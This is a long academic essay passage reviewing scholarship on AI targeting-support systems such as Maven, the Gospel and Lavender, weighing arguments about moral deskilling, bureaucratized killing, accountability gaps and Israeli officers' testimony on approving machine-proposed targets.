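Kelman thought routinization reduces the number of decisions a person makes, and so the occasions when a moral question might come up. He also thought it keeps the person's attention on the details of the task and away from its meaning. Renic and Schwarz find both effects in autonomous weapons. The operator performs one function and sees little of the whole process, and the remaining choices are divided among the people who design the system, write its code and set its parameters.

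The effect on attention carries over to targeting support, but the effect on the number of decisions does not. Software that proposes more targets gives an officer more decisions to make, at least formally, about whether someone should die. A critic therefore has to show that these are decisions in name only. Schwarz and Renic (2025) say this about Maven in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, calling the human sign-off "a mechanized task". They rely on a magazine report that a user could authorise up to 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, but the pace alone doesn't show how much checking other people had already done.

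Routine also removes doubt, which Renic and Schwarz think is useful. In war, some people's identity or guilt is always uncertain, which gives somebody a reason to stop and think. They cite John Emery's phrase "meaningful inefficiencies" for the slow places in a system of war where such thinking can happen. In the rocket crews' case, the analyst's request for a second source would be one. It delays the strike, and during the delay an informant may mention that the man drives a taxi. This part of the argument applies to targeting support without changes. It also suggests a remedy, since the people who design the procedure can keep such delays.

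The last of the processes, dehumanization, deprives victims of their standing as people to whom moral rules apply. That standing depends partly on identity, which for Kelman meant being seen as an individual distinguishable from others. Autonomous weapons and targeting programs both take away identity by reducing a man to a set of features that resemble those of other men. An autonomous weapon then acts on that description without human review. With a targeting program, an officer reviewing the nomination might see footage of the man carrying shopping into the house, or only a target number, depending on what his headquarters puts in the file.

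Renic and Schwarz emphasize Kelman's claim that perpetrators, too, are dehumanized. But in the passage they quote, Kelman attributes the perpetrator's loss of personal agency to "his unquestioning obedience to authority" and "the routinization of his job". His dehumanization therefore results from authorization and routinization. It is the same loss of agency that the argument is supposed to establish, so it can't also be a cause of that loss.

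Part of the case against autonomous weapons does not apply to human operators. Renic and Schwarz admit that systems run by people fall short of good moral standards "constantly". They object that autonomous weapons lack even the capacity to meet such standards, since a machine does not understand what it means to kill someone. An officer at a targeting desk does understand this, so Renic and Schwarz need a different argument about him. They argue that a human presence is worth little without "humanity", by which they mean a commitment to decency and restraint. They ask how confident anyone can be that people in such systems will keep the inclination, "or even the capacity", to check what the machine proposes.

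Losing the capacity for moral agency is very different from losing the inclination to exercise it, but *Crimes of Dispassion* describes agency as "lost, or abdicated". Bauman would say lost and Arendt would say abdicated, and Renic and Schwarz never quite choose between them.

The war in Gaza also can't show how much AI targeting systems contributed to the loss of restraint, because there was another cause. Renic and Schwarz write that hostility toward Palestinians was extensive after the attacks of 7 October, and that the Israeli military had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting. If so, officers had been told to be less restrained whatever software they used. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge this difficulty but insist that a more restrained army would still have trouble with systems built for speed and scale, which may well be true.

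### Moral skill and how people might lose it

Schwarz wrote about targeting support before the Gospel became news. *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, which she wrote around 2020, mentions Maven and a test flight of a Reaper drone with equipment that could find and track a target and propose it to a human operator. She argued that people who work inside such systems become "de-skilled" as moral agents.

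Schwarz again starts from Anders, this time from his idea of Promethean shame. He thought people feel inferior to the machines they make, because engineers can repair and improve a machine while its makers stay as they are. Ashamed of their slowness, people hand over their hardest decisions to machines and begin to judge themselves by a machine's standards, such as speed. In 1956 Anders was already describing computers as "electronic conscience automatons", which took responsibility for a decision while the human being stood aside, relieved.

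Schwarz adds two more practical mechanisms. The first is that designers often build interfaces that favour acting over waiting, such as the red notification dots that prompt people to open their phones. She concedes that there is too little research on military screens, but infers from phones and video games that the same probably happens there. The second is a lack of practice. She borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" from David Whetham, who teaches military ethics, for the idea that people do the right thing more easily if they have thought about a similar situation before. Operators who rarely have to think through hard cases lose this ability.

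The evidence for this atrophy is thin. Schwarz cites Missy Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, who found that automated decision aids can reduce their users' situational awareness and skill. Schwarz then says that the lost skills include ethical thinking. They may, but a pilot who gets worse at flying because he uses autopilot too often doesn't necessarily get worse at noticing that an order is wrong.

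Schwarz makes the point about speed more strongly in her 2025 essay *On the new demise of ethics*. She calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible" with ethical deliberation, and says that the person who administers a calculation about who may die becomes "a functional element" in the data infrastructure. Her definition of moral agency includes being able to *take* responsibility toward others, which requires time and room to reflect. She also objects to moral philosophy that treats killing as a puzzle with variables, as in the trolley problem, where someone must choose whether to let a runaway trolley kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. She thinks armies do something similar when they turn permissible civilian deaths into a collateral damage figure. Staff can do that without AI, as the sample target sheet showed, so much of her objection seems to be to numerical targeting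 in general.

Speed and moral thought may be compatible. Muscle memory is valuable because it lets people act well when they have no time to deliberate, so Schwarz's earlier essay gives a reason to think that an officer who has practised on hard cases could judge a new one quickly. Even if a program ranks two hundred phones in a second, the officer's commander decides how long he has to judge them, and the pressure to hurry comes from the demand for targets. Schwarz would presumably answer that armies buy these systems to go faster, so they won't let their staff take their time. That prediction is plausible, but it makes the danger depend on choices that commanders could make differently, which is a weaker claim than saying that speed and moral thought are incompatible.

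The fuller theory of moral deskilling comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The word "deskilling" goes back to Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that factory owners used automation and the division of labour to strip workers of their craft. Vallor applied it to soldiers from 2013 onward. She follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by practising them, much as they learn a trade. A soldier becomes discriminating in the use of force by repeatedly facing situations that call for discrimination. If a machine takes over those situations, experienced soldiers lose the skill and recruits never acquire it. Vallor did not consider this inevitable, but warned that it would happen without precautions.

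Güneysu combines Vallor with Kelman and reports two objections to Vallor. Nigel Biggar, a theologian, holds that soldiers working with AI will be "differently skilled" and need not be worse. Guha and Galliott say Vallor has only "speculatively observed" the moral deskilling of soldiers. Güneysu replies to Biggar that swapping a higher skill for a lower one is still deskilling, but this assumes that the new skill is lower, which Biggar disputes. He answers Guha and Galliott that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work, including nursing, so one should expect it in armies too. This reply has some force, but the civilian studies he describes concern professional skill, and Schwarz made the same inference from professional to moral skill without much evidence.

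Güneysu goes further than Vallor and claims to see the first signs of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers in Gaza. Some of them mocked dead and grieving Palestinians, and one filmed the demolition of a building as a birthday present for his two-year-old daughter. This is weak evidence for the theory, because nothing suggests that the soldier who made the film had been approving target nominations from a screen. Güneysu himself lists other causes, including years of occupation, permissive rules of engagement and the normalization of violence in Israeli society. He also concedes that further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanization is due to AI.

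The effects of Kelman's processes of authorization and routine should fade once a person leaves the situation, whereas a lost skill stays lost for a while. One could therefore test for deskilling by comparing officers who have spent a year approving a machine's nominations with officers who have never used the machine, giving both groups a list that analysts drew up by hand and plenty of time to check it. If the first group checked the list just as well, the software would have changed their working conditions without damaging their judgement. None of the writers on moral deskilling discussed here reports such a test on targeting staff.

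### Four objections

The philosopher Deane Baker, who wrote a book defending autonomous weapons, denies that anyone hands a decision over to a machine. Renic and Schwarz report his view that an autonomous weapon carries out the intentions of the people who chose to use it, who remain the only moral actors involved. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, agrees. He says such weapons don't decide anything and "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". Renic and Schwarz call this "true but incomplete". Engineers train a learning system rather than writing its rules, and they keep updating it, so the people who deploy it can't be sure what it will do.

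Heller points to a precedent for that uncertainty in "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers sometimes shoot into a place to find out whether the enemy is there, without knowing whom they may hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what it is to kill a person, and that programming a weapon in advance isn't the same as deciding to kill in the moment.

Baker's objection is harder to answer when the criticism is applied to AI targeting support, because a person approves each target shortly before the strike. The reply about unpredictable weapons no longer helps. The critics have to argue that someone can formally approve a target while hardly making a decision. Baker's point establishes who can be held accountable for a strike, or at least who is recorded as approving it, but not whether that person examined anything.

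Heller (2023) also complains that critics of autonomous weapons idealise soldiers. He claims that nearly every critique rests on the fact that the weapons aren't human, and he responds with a long list of human biases. Schwarz and Renic reply that no critic they know of thinks humans in war are even mostly good. They stress instead that humans wrote the laws of war for flawed humans, and that a machine has no sense of what a life is worth. They add that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines, and they are right that some of his evidence came from companies' own marketing.

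In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) asks why a human killer's understanding of death should lead to less killing. He finds no answer in their commentary and concludes that they simply assume human war is humane war. He also briefly discusses targeting support, arguing that software enables soldiers' judgement rather than hampering it if it helps them identify lawful targets more accurately than they otherwise would. Whether it does so, he says, is "an empirical question". He accepts that automation bias is real, but says it does harm only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, he argues, the danger is that a human will distrust it without good reason.

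That is correct, but the officer doesn't know in advance which nominations are wrong, and finding out is supposed to be his job. An army could do without him if it knew the list was reliable, but it can learn this only from people who check the list, before or after the strikes.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a different case for machines. He argues that soldiers commit atrocities out of anger and frustration, and that engineers can build robots without either. Renic and Schwarz accept that rage causes atrocities, but they cite the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who thought that cold violence should disturb people far more than "the beast of rage in man". Both sides describe a real problem, but neither counts how many people die from each kind of violence. Arkin's advantage is smaller at a targeting desk, where nobody is under fire. Staff there can still want revenge after an attack on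 their own country, and although a target's score is calculated without emotion, the people who choose the threshold for it may want revenge too.

Arkin has also designed software to keep a human responsible. His "ethical governor" checks a planned strike against the law of war and the rules of engagement, then shows the operator whether he has permission to fire and, on request, the reasons for a refusal. He needs a second operator and a key to override it. Schwarz objects that such a program can't detect that it has mistaken a civilian for a fighter, or that someone has set the acceptable number of civilian deaths too high. She also expects hurried operators to trust it. Her first objection seems right, since the program's results depend on the accuracy of the information it receives. But requiring two people to override a refusal also creates the kind of delay Emery recommends, which might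 lead some officers to stop when they would never have done so by themselves.

Cappuccio and colleagues (2022) argue that autonomous weapons could relieve soldiers of "the burden of killing" and spare them moral injury. Renic and Schwarz find this compelling as a story but too speculative. Schwarz also disagrees on a more basic level. She believes that a moral agent ought to "feel the weight" of a decision to kill, and she lists moral relief among the temptations of AI. Cappuccio and colleagues hope to relieve soldiers of something very close to what she wants them to keep. Who is right depends partly on whether people who feel the weight also check more carefully. If they don't, their suffering protects nobody and is hard to justify imposing on them.

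AI targeting support may bring neither the relief nor the vigilance. The officer still signs off, so he can still find out later what he approved, like the officer who approved the strike on the taxi driver. Knowing he could have checked might make that worse.

### From weaker agency to weaker restraint

Heller's accusation that the link between human agency and restraint is "left unstated" is fair to the commentary he was answering, but less fair to *Crimes of Dispassion*, which does argue for the link. Renic and Schwarz say there that categories of legitimate targets are often too broad, either because the rules are too broad or because someone has applied them badly. People can notice the individual who doesn't belong only if they are paying attention, so weaker agency means fewer interventions and more deaths of people who should not have been killed.

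Some rough algebra shows what this argument needs. Let N be the number of nominations, *e* the share that are wrong, and *c* the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. The number of wrongful strikes is then

N × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose that analysts working by hand produce 100 nominations, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors. Four wrongful strikes get through. Now suppose that software cuts the error rate to 5 per cent, but reviewers trust it and catch only 20 per cent of the errors, so four wrongful strikes still get through. The reviewers have become much worse at their job, as the critics fear, but no more innocent people have died than before. If the software also lets the same staff process 500 nominations, however, the number of wrongful strikes rises to 20.

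These numbers are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. The claim about moral agency is about *c*, while Heller's hopes depend on *e*. Renic and Schwarz's claim that systems like the Gospel exist to expand the list of targets is about N. Increasing N would kill more people by mistake even if every officer's conscience were sound, so a critic who is wrong about moral agency could still be right to fear these systems.

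The algebra also counts only mistakes, whereas Renic and Schwarz care about restraint when the rules permit a strike. An officer might decline to bomb a house at night even though the lawyer has cleared it. Heller doubts that such mercy makes war more humane overall, because compassion comes with biases and other emotions. He may be too pessimistic, but the critics do need some reason to believe that people with more discretion would mostly use it to hold back. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could refuse to shoot, and most of them still shot. Güneysu gives another example in American "signature strikes", which killed people for behaving like terrorists although nobody knew their names. Several people watched the video before each strike, sometimes from different places, and they still attacked weddings. Güneysu takes this as a warning about what machines would do with less supervision,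 but Heller could cite it as evidence that human supervisors are unreliable too.

The historical cases can't show that systematization weakens restraint, because Renic and Schwarz chose them for having ended in atrocity or scandal. Testing the claim would also require campaigns in which staff killed by list and procedure but stayed within strict limits, and Renic and Schwarz don't look for any.

Dehumanization is the part of the argument that has been studied most in experiments, and the results are mixed. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Valdesolo, Graham and Rai ran five experiments on how seeing people as less than human affects willingness to harm them. It made participants more willing to harm victims for gain, but not more willing to harm people they thought deserved it. In their surveys, dehumanization was associated with support for drone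 strikes that kill civilians, but not for strikes that kill terrorists. The participants weren't soldiers, and they were giving opinions about violence, not carrying it out. Still, most officers on a targeting staff presumably believe that the man listed as a target is a fighter who deserves to be on the list. If the pattern holds for them, reducing him to a score would do little to their willingness to kill him, but it could make them willing to kill more of his neighbours with him.

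## Asaro and Suchman on targeting as organised labour

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, start from the job of the person who kills, whereas Renic and Schwarz ask what a targeting system does to that person's conscience. Asaro and Suchman read official documents, training material and accounts of the work, and look at what appears on the screens, to learn how an organisation has divided a task and whom anyone could question about the result.

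Suchman worked this way long before she wrote about war. In the 1980s, at a Xerox research laboratory, she filmed people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help program. The program based its advice on the few actions it could register, such as pressing a button or opening a cover. If someone misunderstood a step, the program could keep giving advice as though nothing were wrong, and the user couldn't tell what it had registered. Some of these users were computer scientists, so carelessness was a poor explanation. An officer who sees a target's score but none of the choices behind it has a similar problem.

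### Asaro on the drone crew as a workforce

In *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing*, Asaro (2013) studied the pilots, sensor operators, analysts and commanders behind American armed drones. He drew on military studies of stress, journalists' reports and *5,000 Feet is the Best*, a short film by the artist Omer Fast, based on an interview with a drone pilot. In the film, someone tells a drone operator that he isn't a real pilot. Asaro treats the operator as a worker in a large organisation, whose labour the word "unmanned" conceals.

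Asaro traces the organisation of targeting work back to scientific management. Around 1900, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor timed factory workers, broke their jobs into small motions and left managers to decide the best way of doing each one. This moved much of a skilled machinist's knowledge to the planning office. In the 1990s, consultants sold companies "business process re-engineering", redesigning a whole sequence of work around computers instead of speeding up the existing steps.

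According to Asaro, the military divided the drone crew's labour in the same spirit and reorganised it into professional careers under technological supervision. On a Predator drone, a pilot flies the aircraft and a sensor operator handles the cameras. Analysts at another base interpret the video, and a commander at a third location may authorise the attack. The network that carries the video to the crew also lets their superiors see the same video.

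The military also divides the decision to kill. Asaro describes it as distributed among people whom the chain of command designates as responsible. His phrase "bureaucratized killing" covers this arrangement of specialised jobs, procedures, supervision and official responsibility. It differs slightly from Bauman's "floated responsibility", in which officials can always refer the moral question to someone else, because a chain of command does name someone responsible. But that person relies on the work of unnamed people when deciding, and may know little about how they did it.

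In the conclusion that Gregory quotes at length in *Angry Eyes (2)*, Asaro writes that drone operators do not treat the job as a video game, although many play such games and notice the resemblance. They know that real people live or die by their decisions, but they are less aware of how much they interpret what they see. The crew and analysts decide together whether a patch of heat on the screen is a soldier, a civilian or a possible insurgent, and they may see different things in the same footage.

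Asaro also argues that the equipment limits what an operator can do. A soldier in the street can bandage someone or push a stalled car, but a drone operator can only watch and choose whether to kill, so the only categories he can act on are "friends, enemies, and potential enemies." This is a little too strong, since a crew can also report children at the scene or ask for more time. Still, the argument explains how a sincere person might come to see a street mainly as a set of possible threats.

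Such divided work went badly on 21 February 2010, when American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed 23 unarmed Afghans. A Predator drone had been following the vehicles, and Gregory reconstructs from the military investigation who was watching its video. The drone's crew was watching from Nevada, image analysts from Florida, and special forces staff from Kandahar and Bagram. The ground commander was with his troops in the village of Khod.

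The night officer at Kandahar had been in the post for three weeks and did little more than monitor events. His more experienced replacement doubted that the vehicles were an immediate threat and sent for a military lawyer. At Bagram, a colonel misread the video and insisted that the vehicles were heading for the troops. The vehicles were 5 km from Khod when the drone crew first saw them and 12 km away when the helicopters attacked. The lawyer recommended stopping them with a show of force, and he and his colleagues began to arrange it. Nobody told the ground commander about this plan. The lawyer and his colleagues did not know that the commander had already cleared the helicopters to fire, and they were watching the screen when the first vehicle exploded.

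Several of these people judged the situation well, but this had no effect because the organisation did not pass their judgement on to the man who was about to act. A test of each person's moral agency would not have revealed the problem. The case also counts against the idea that divided work always prevents answerability, because the investigators could question those involved and establish who had known what. They had more trouble checking the ground commander's claim that he had reported his intention to attack. The written record of his reports stopped at 6.30 am, about two hours before the strike, and nobody disclosed why.

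Asaro found considerable strain among the operators. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites him for the finding that active-duty drone pilots suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder as often as pilots of manned aircraft, and sometimes more often. It adds that such figures may be too low because a diagnosis carries a stigma and can damage a career. According to Utrecht University, Asaro uses the phrase "bureaucratized killing" to highlight the contrast between this emotional toll and the technocratic way the work proceeds. Operators can therefore take part in bureaucratized killing, in his sense, and still be very upset by it.

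The cause of the strain is less clear. Gregory quotes an Air Force doctor, Colonel Hernando Ortega, who said that crews mostly blamed their working conditions, such as long hours at a screen and abrupt shifts between war and home. Nurses on night shifts could make similar complaints, so exhaustion is poor evidence that crew members feel responsible, though they may well feel both.

The way an organisation divides its work is not evidence of what a particular worker feels. Adams and Barrie accuse the bureaucracy behind covert drone killing of moral indifference. That may be a fair description of the programme, but its staff could be anguished, bored or proud. Asaro's claim that operators are well aware of the consequences needs evidence from the operators themselves, and in 2013 he had little of it. Jevglevskaja and Galliott pointed out in *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that only a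 handful of pilots and sensor operators had spoken openly, partly because security rules forbid them to discuss their work in detail. Jevglevskaja and Galliott's own sources include the same film that Asaro used. Others have since gathered more direct evidence from crews, such as the personal diaries in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*.

### Suchman on who makes the category

The operators Asaro describes interpret people on a screen. Suchman (2020), in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, asks where the categories these operators use come from. She begins with the word "accuracy", which can mean that a missile hits its target or that the target was the right one. Officials offer evidence that missiles hit their targets and let their audience assume that the targets were the right ones.

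She starts from Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The people who aimed those missiles at military installations knew what their targets were, so they worried about whether the missiles would hit them. In counterterrorism the enemy wears no uniform, and the hard part is identifying the target before launch. Engineers similarly distinguish between checking that a system meets its specification and checking that the specification suits the world, and a bomb that goes through the taxi driver's bedroom window has passed only the first check.

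John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested in 2012 that no earlier weapon had let its users distinguish so well between a member of al-Qaeda and a civilian. Suchman answers with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for air strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau could identify 52 as high-profile targets, 190 as children and 534 as other civilians. It listed the remaining 2,565, about 77 per cent of the dead, as "other".

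These figures undermine Brennan's confidence, but they don't show that most of the dead were civilians. The government may also have identified some of them and kept the information secret. The more important limitation for the thesis about AI targeting support is that all these people died before the Pentagon started Maven in 2017. If the American targeting system failed them, people caused that failure with little help from machine learning.

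Suchman argues that the apparatus that uses targeting data also produces them. Her example comes from Letitia Long, who in 2013 headed the American agency that analyses satellite and aerial images. Long promoted "activity-based intelligence", which searches for enemies by what they do because they look like everyone else. In practice, Suchman says, analysts reduce activity to movement, and movement to changes between video frames that a computer can detect. A man driving at night is recorded as a moving shape at an unusual hour, and the data don't include his reason for driving.

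An organisation may also look mainly for what it already wants to find. Suchman cites Jon Lindsay, who served with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and later wrote about how it generated targets. The task force preferred raids, and its intelligence work kept identifying people to raid at the expense of any broader understanding of the province.

Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) applies this argument to machine learning. Engineers train and test a program on labelled examples, which they call "ground truth". People choose and label these examples, though the term suggests direct knowledge of the world. For Lavender, the Israeli system, the examples were reportedly people whom the military already regarded as militants. The program then scored other residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched those examples.

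Some invented figures for the rocket-crew case show what the person who receives such a score can't see. Suppose that the software compares 40,000 phones, of which 100 really belong to rocket crews. It correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The number of innocent people on the list is then

39,900 × 0.01 = 399.

Fewer than one in five of the 489 people flagged belong to a rocket crew, yet the developers could truthfully report that the software had classified about 99 per cent of the phones correctly. This is partly because rocket crew members are rare. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has made the related point that terrorism is too rare to supply much training data, and Suchman quotes him on this to argue against him.

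The developers' test could also miss mistakes in the labels, whatever percentage it reports, because the developers find errors by comparing the software's results with those labels. If whoever prepared the examples had marked the crews' regular drivers as crew members, the software would flag the taxi driver and the test would count this as correct.

Labels can also make what an image shows look more certain than it is. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* reproduces an aerial photograph that Israel's lawyers showed to the International Court of Justice. A white line surrounds a building labelled "hospital", and a man inside the line is labelled "terrorist". Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, concluded that the building was residential and stood outside the hospital grounds. A viewer could see that the man was inside the line but could not tell from the photograph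 whether the line was in the right place.

Suchman argues that the label "AI" hides the people who do all this. Workers labelled 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training data, using 38 categories. The Pentagon has not published the list, but one reported category was "ISIS pickup truck", and Suchman asks what makes a pickup recognisable as an ISIS truck. Saying that "the AI" found a target leaves out the officials who chose these categories and the workers who applied them. Suchman likes her colleague Andrew Clement's suggestion that "AI" should stand for "algorithmic intensification", which implies that there was already something to intensify. In *Death by Data*, Fitzgerald (2025) builds on her argument and calls the work in these partly automated bureaucracies "lethal labor".

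The operator therefore approves people under a category that he did not make and can do little to check. The analyst in the rocket-crew case can investigate whether the phone belongs to this man, or whether an informant has seen him with the crews. But she can't tell whether the pattern is good evidence that someone belongs to a crew, because she sees neither the examples behind it nor the people the software didn't flag. If she rejects the taxi driver, she saves him, but the pattern stays in the software and may flag another driver the next night.

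In early 2024, Suchman wrote that the war in Gaza had changed the argument for AI targeting systems from accuracy to speed. She relied partly on an Israeli military spokesman's statement that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". That remark about the bombing can't by itself establish what the software was for, but her inference is more convincing alongside her observation that a campaign on that scale needed an unbroken supply of targets. She also argues that armies that have paid for vast surveillance feel obliged to use the data, even when it is doubtful, so some of the pressure on an operator may come from earlier spending.

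Suchman concludes that technology cannot solve misidentification, and that automating the analysis can only make matters worse. Her evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Robert Work, the official who set up Maven, later hypothesized that AI would reduce misidentification. Suchman calls this magical thinking because a program reproduces the categories it learns from. That is true of bad categories, but people also misapply good ones, for example when a tired analyst mistakes a shovel for a rifle, and a program might make that mistake less often.

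People could find out whether it does by visiting the places that were bombed. The journalist Azmat Khan did this in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, and she and her team analysed more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian deaths. Suchman uses Khan's findings to show that the military failed to detect civilians, investigate on the ground or hold anyone accountable. The findings also show that outsiders can check the military's categories against what happened. The military had far more money and could have done so too, so the operator's ignorance was partly a result of the military's choices.

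Suchman differs most on this point from Schwarz, who fears that the work damages the operator's capacity for moral judgement. On Suchman's account, an operator with an excellent conscience would still approve the wrong people as targets if his institution had defined the threat badly. Giving operators an extra hour for each file would help to distinguish the two views, though both could be partly right. If Schwarz is right, operators would probably use the time to think and catch more mistakes, whereas if Suchman is right, they would probably catch few more unless they could also get evidence from outside the system.

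Suchman gives some attention to the operator's psychology. She quotes Lauren Wilcox, a feminist scholar of security, who argued after studying the Uruzgan attack that better images are unlikely to prevent mistakes when viewers already feel that the people in them are dangerous. An analysis of military documents can make this psychological claim plausible without establishing it for any particular viewer.

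### Alibis and crumple zones

Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, calls the human in the loop a "convenient fallacy", though it is the usual reassurance about AI targeting support. Officials can point to the human when critics say that machines are doing the killing, and to the machine's calculations when critics ask why humans killed so many people. Downey describes the operator as an "ancillary agent" in a network, with little effect on the result.

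As part of his case, Downey traces AI to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control, and says its inventors always aimed at automation. That may be true, but what engineers wanted in the 1940s does not determine how a headquarters uses software now.

Downey is more persuasive about thresholds. Somebody has to decide what score makes a person a potential target. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 could add hundreds of names without anyone changing the software or considering a single person on the list. Downey suggests that where humans did intervene in Gaza, they seem to have widened the category of target instead of questioning it.

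If so, human judgement had a very large effect on the killing, but it came from whoever set the threshold. The officer who approved the individual strikes may have contributed much less. Downey cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay as opponents because they argue that AI makes human judgement more important to military power. They mean judgement about such things as a commander's intentions and the rules of engagement, which leaders still have to decide. Their argument seems compatible with Downey's point about thresholds, since judgement could become more important among senior staff and less important for the person who approves each name.

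Bode describes the operator's loss in less absolute terms. She defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that it arises from the way people and machines work together. American and British military documents tend to treat the machine as a tool and give humans and machines the work each does best. Bode objects that dividing the work this way also changes how people do their part. Someone who monitors a usually reliable machine, for instance, struggles to stay vigilant. The software can search more data than any staff could, but it leaves out context that people use to understand behaviour, and it can't indicate when it has no answer.

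Bode calls the result "distributed agency" and places it on a spectrum. In one headquarters, an analyst might form a suspicion and use the software to look for evidence against it. In another, an analyst might use the same software to generate a ranked list, which she then confirms. Bode would place the first arrangement nearer the human end. She suggests tracking such practices over time, which could show whether operators were losing agency and how quickly.

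However, helping to cause a death is different from being answerable for it. Nobody can cross-examine or punish a ranking program. If an officer told a court that his agency had been distributed, the judges could reply as Arendt did to the cog defence, by asking about his own part. Bode treats distributed agency as a serious problem for law and ethics rather than an excuse, though a defence lawyer might use it as one.

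The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how an operator may become a "moral crumple zone" when someone is held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, even though that person may have had little control over what happened.

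One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to take over without warning. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish's argument holds even if the pilots were partly at fault, as long as their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control.

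Elish's work on drones follows the same approach as Asaro's. In *24/7*, she used fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 to study Air Force drone operations as divided labour. In *Displaced Workers* (2018), she argued that new machines often hide human work without eliminating it. When a person's work is hard to see, their limited control is also easy to overlook after an accident.

The officer who approved the strike on the taxi driver could easily end up in a moral crumple zone. His name is on the approval, and investigators could establish that he looked at the sheet for half a minute. They would find it much harder to identify whoever chose the examples of rocket crews, or whoever decided how many files he would get that night. This complicates the critics' complaint that nobody answers for such killing, because an army might ignore most of its mistakes but punish the most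 junior person who signed when one becomes a scandal.

Elish's examples come mainly from civilian accidents, so they don't show how often this happens in targeting. The Uruzgan investigation fits her account only partly, because it criticised the Predator crew's reporting but also severely criticised the command posts, so senior people were blamed too.

### Filler on the gap as a choice

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any accountability gap around AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the nature of AI. The chapter, from a book by a US Defense Department institute, approaches the problem through military command, with the captain of a US Navy ship as its model. If her crew causes a collision through negligence while she is asleep, the navy relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that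 could act properly without her. In Filler's view, a commander who delegates work to software likewise remains responsible.

Filler distinguishes this from traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its result. Human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, and a program can keep better records of the information it used. The program can't be held responsible, but its log can provide the evidence needed to hold a commander to account.

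His principle also covers cases where the approving officer could not reasonably have discovered the error. Filler holds that commanders may not use a system whose behaviour they can't reliably understand in the setting where they use it. If the category was impossible to check, whoever put it into service anyway is culpable. This moves the blame from the approving officer to headquarters, roughly where Suchman thinks it belongs. But Suchman wants money diverted from these systems to diplomacy, while Filler thinks that a commander who refuses AI that would have reduced civilian deaths is also responsible for the people who die as a result.

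Filler shares some of the critics' fears about how leaders will use such systems. He warns that they may treat the machine's output as "moral insulation", with scores and procedures separating them from the decision to kill. He also calls AI a "moral car wash", which lets leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act. They could claim they lacked knowledge or control, which would dilute their responsibility and leave the blame with operators who had no practical ability to intervene. This shift of blame closely resembles Elish's crumple zone. Filler is also predicting how leaders will feel, which he cannot confirm by arguing about the duties of command.

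The comparison with the navy has a weakness, because everyone knows when two ships have collided, but a mistaken strike can look like a successful one unless somebody investigates it. Khan examined military assessments of deaths that someone had already reported, and even then she found little accountability. Filler shows that a military could close the gap, but not that its leaders would want to, especially if they might be found responsible themselves.

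How far investigators can trace responsibility depends on what the log records. A log that begins when a nomination reaches the officer's screen would make him easier to blame but contain almost nothing about his superiors. To support the kind of command responsibility Filler describes, the log would also have to record who chose the training examples, who set the threshold and who decided how long the officer had for each file.

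## What Israeli officers said about approving machine-proposed targets

Much of the public testimony about approving targets from the Gospel and Lavender comes through one journalist, Yuval Abraham, an Israeli who writes for +972 Magazine, which Israelis and Palestinians run together, and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. He described the Gospel, which proposes buildings, in +972's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), and Lavender, which rates people, in its *‘Lavender’* (April 2024). The testimony comes from some of the people who do the kind of job the critics' theories are about.

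### Who spoke, and how Abraham checked them

Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including air force personnel, for the Gospel report. Some knew the work only from earlier operations in Gaza. His six sources on Lavender were all intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets. At least two had worked in target operations rooms.

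The most famous lines about Lavender come from one senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B. He gave the figure of twenty seconds per target and said that the machine "did it coldly". Later coverage can make his remarks seem to come from several people. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which retells the Guardian's version, attributes his remark about being a stamp of approval to one source and his remark about coldness to another. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's version is not independent confirmation.

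In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three people to confirm a claim, and often four or five. His article attributes the figure of 37,000 people marked by Lavender to four sources, and the limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths to two. He says The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20. Several sources described what officers checked before approving a target, but the twenty-second figure is B.'s own estimate.

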